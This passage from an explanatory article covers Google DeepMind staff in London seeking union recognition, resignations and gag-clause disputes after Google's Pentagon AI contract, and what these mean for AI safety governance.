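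Google still agreed to a contract that allows its AI to be used for "any lawful purpose" on classified networks. The contract includes a statement that the military should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner argues that "should not" is not binding, and that Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's. Google has defended the agreement as part of an industry-wide effort to support national security.

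A week or so later, the Communication Workers Union announced that 98 percent of its members at the laboratory had backed a bid for recognition. That is an impressive figure, but it covers union members only, and the union did not publish how many there were. As Nolan reported, the bid would secure representation for about 1,000 people attached to the London office. They had four main demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the American and Israeli militaries
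- the return of the dropped pledge on weapons and surveillance
- an independent ethics body
- a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds

On 20 May, Google declined to recognise the Communication Workers Union and its partner, Unite, but offered to meet them through Acas, the public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). A union official later complained that Google had sent human resources staff who treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot. Google told WIRED that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

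Other British rights have helped a little. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that a third union, Prospect, could recruit in Google's King's Cross offices because a new law lets unions into workplaces. Google would have no such duty in Mountain View.

By 1 December the ballot had still not taken place, and the number of staff involved had risen to about 1,200, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Google DeepMind had about 5,600 employees in September 2025, so the union would represent roughly a fifth of them if the laboratory has not grown much since. Employees told Steinhorn that management worries about losing people who are hard to replace. They also said Google argues that staff can bargain over matters such as hours and holidays, but not over which contracts the company takes. That legal argument could matter more than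 the result of the vote.

The law seems to favour Google on this point. When the committee orders a British employer to recognise a union, the union gains a legal right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The unions could therefore win the ballot and still have no right to discuss an ethics body or the Pentagon. The right to refuse work may be their most promising demand, because they can at least present it as a condition of employment. It would also be the most useful to safety staff. An engineer in London could refuse to remove a safeguard they thought essential, although Google could then ask someone in California to remove it.

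### The resignations

Several people, including Turner, left after the agreement rather than wait. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, stopped work the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts Liguori, who objected to what Google was already doing, with researchers who had quit over fears that AI might turn on humanity. A Google director also resigned over the agreement and wrote that management had "lost its moral compass", according to TechRadar's *Google management has lost its moral compass*.

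Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who left earlier in October, told the BBC that Google's governance was too weak both for military use and for developing superintelligence safely. He thought Google had little knowledge of what the Pentagon did with its models and no apparent power to control or veto it. Google answered that it reviews public-sector contracts under a consistent process, gives staff safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. These remarks come from 王's (2026) Chinese summary of the BBC's report, in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*.

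Google has kept the Pentagon agreement despite all of this. It did stop bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, and Turner takes this as a sign that the review can sometimes block a project. Nobody has shown that pressure from London caused Google to withdraw.

The clearest change concerned employment contracts. When Liguori resigned, she revealed that hers banned her from criticising the company for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google said in November it would ease the terms for new hires. Google denied applying the ban to people who had left, according to Radar Digital (2026). Steinhorn reported that by December Google was also considering changing existing contracts.

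This result is modest but relevant to AGI safety. British law already voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected whistleblowing disclosure. But a researcher who merely thinks Google is releasing models too quickly may not qualify for that protection, and might stay quiet because of the ban. Liguori said colleagues feared retaliation and felt watched. If Google amends the old contracts, people who know how it tests Gemini will find it easier to describe what they saw.

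It is less clear that London deserves special credit for the pressure. Turner, who seems to have been based in California, organised a petition to Dean that about 250 people in Google DeepMind and Google Research signed within a day or two. In March, Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Some American officials then worried that Google might back out of an agreement, as it had in 2018 when employees across the company protested against Project Maven. Staff pressure on both sides of the Atlantic may have made Google a less attractive supplier for a few weeks, a larger effect than the union has achieved so far.

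The union could have a more lasting effect than a petition, because Google could not ignore a recognised union once public interest faded. British employees with enough service can also challenge an unfair dismissal, while most Californians work "at will" and can lose their jobs without a stated reason. A safety leader in London and their team therefore risk somewhat less by arguing with executives in Mountain View. If the staff vote for the union, Google will have to decide whether to discuss an ethics body, though the law doesn't require it to.
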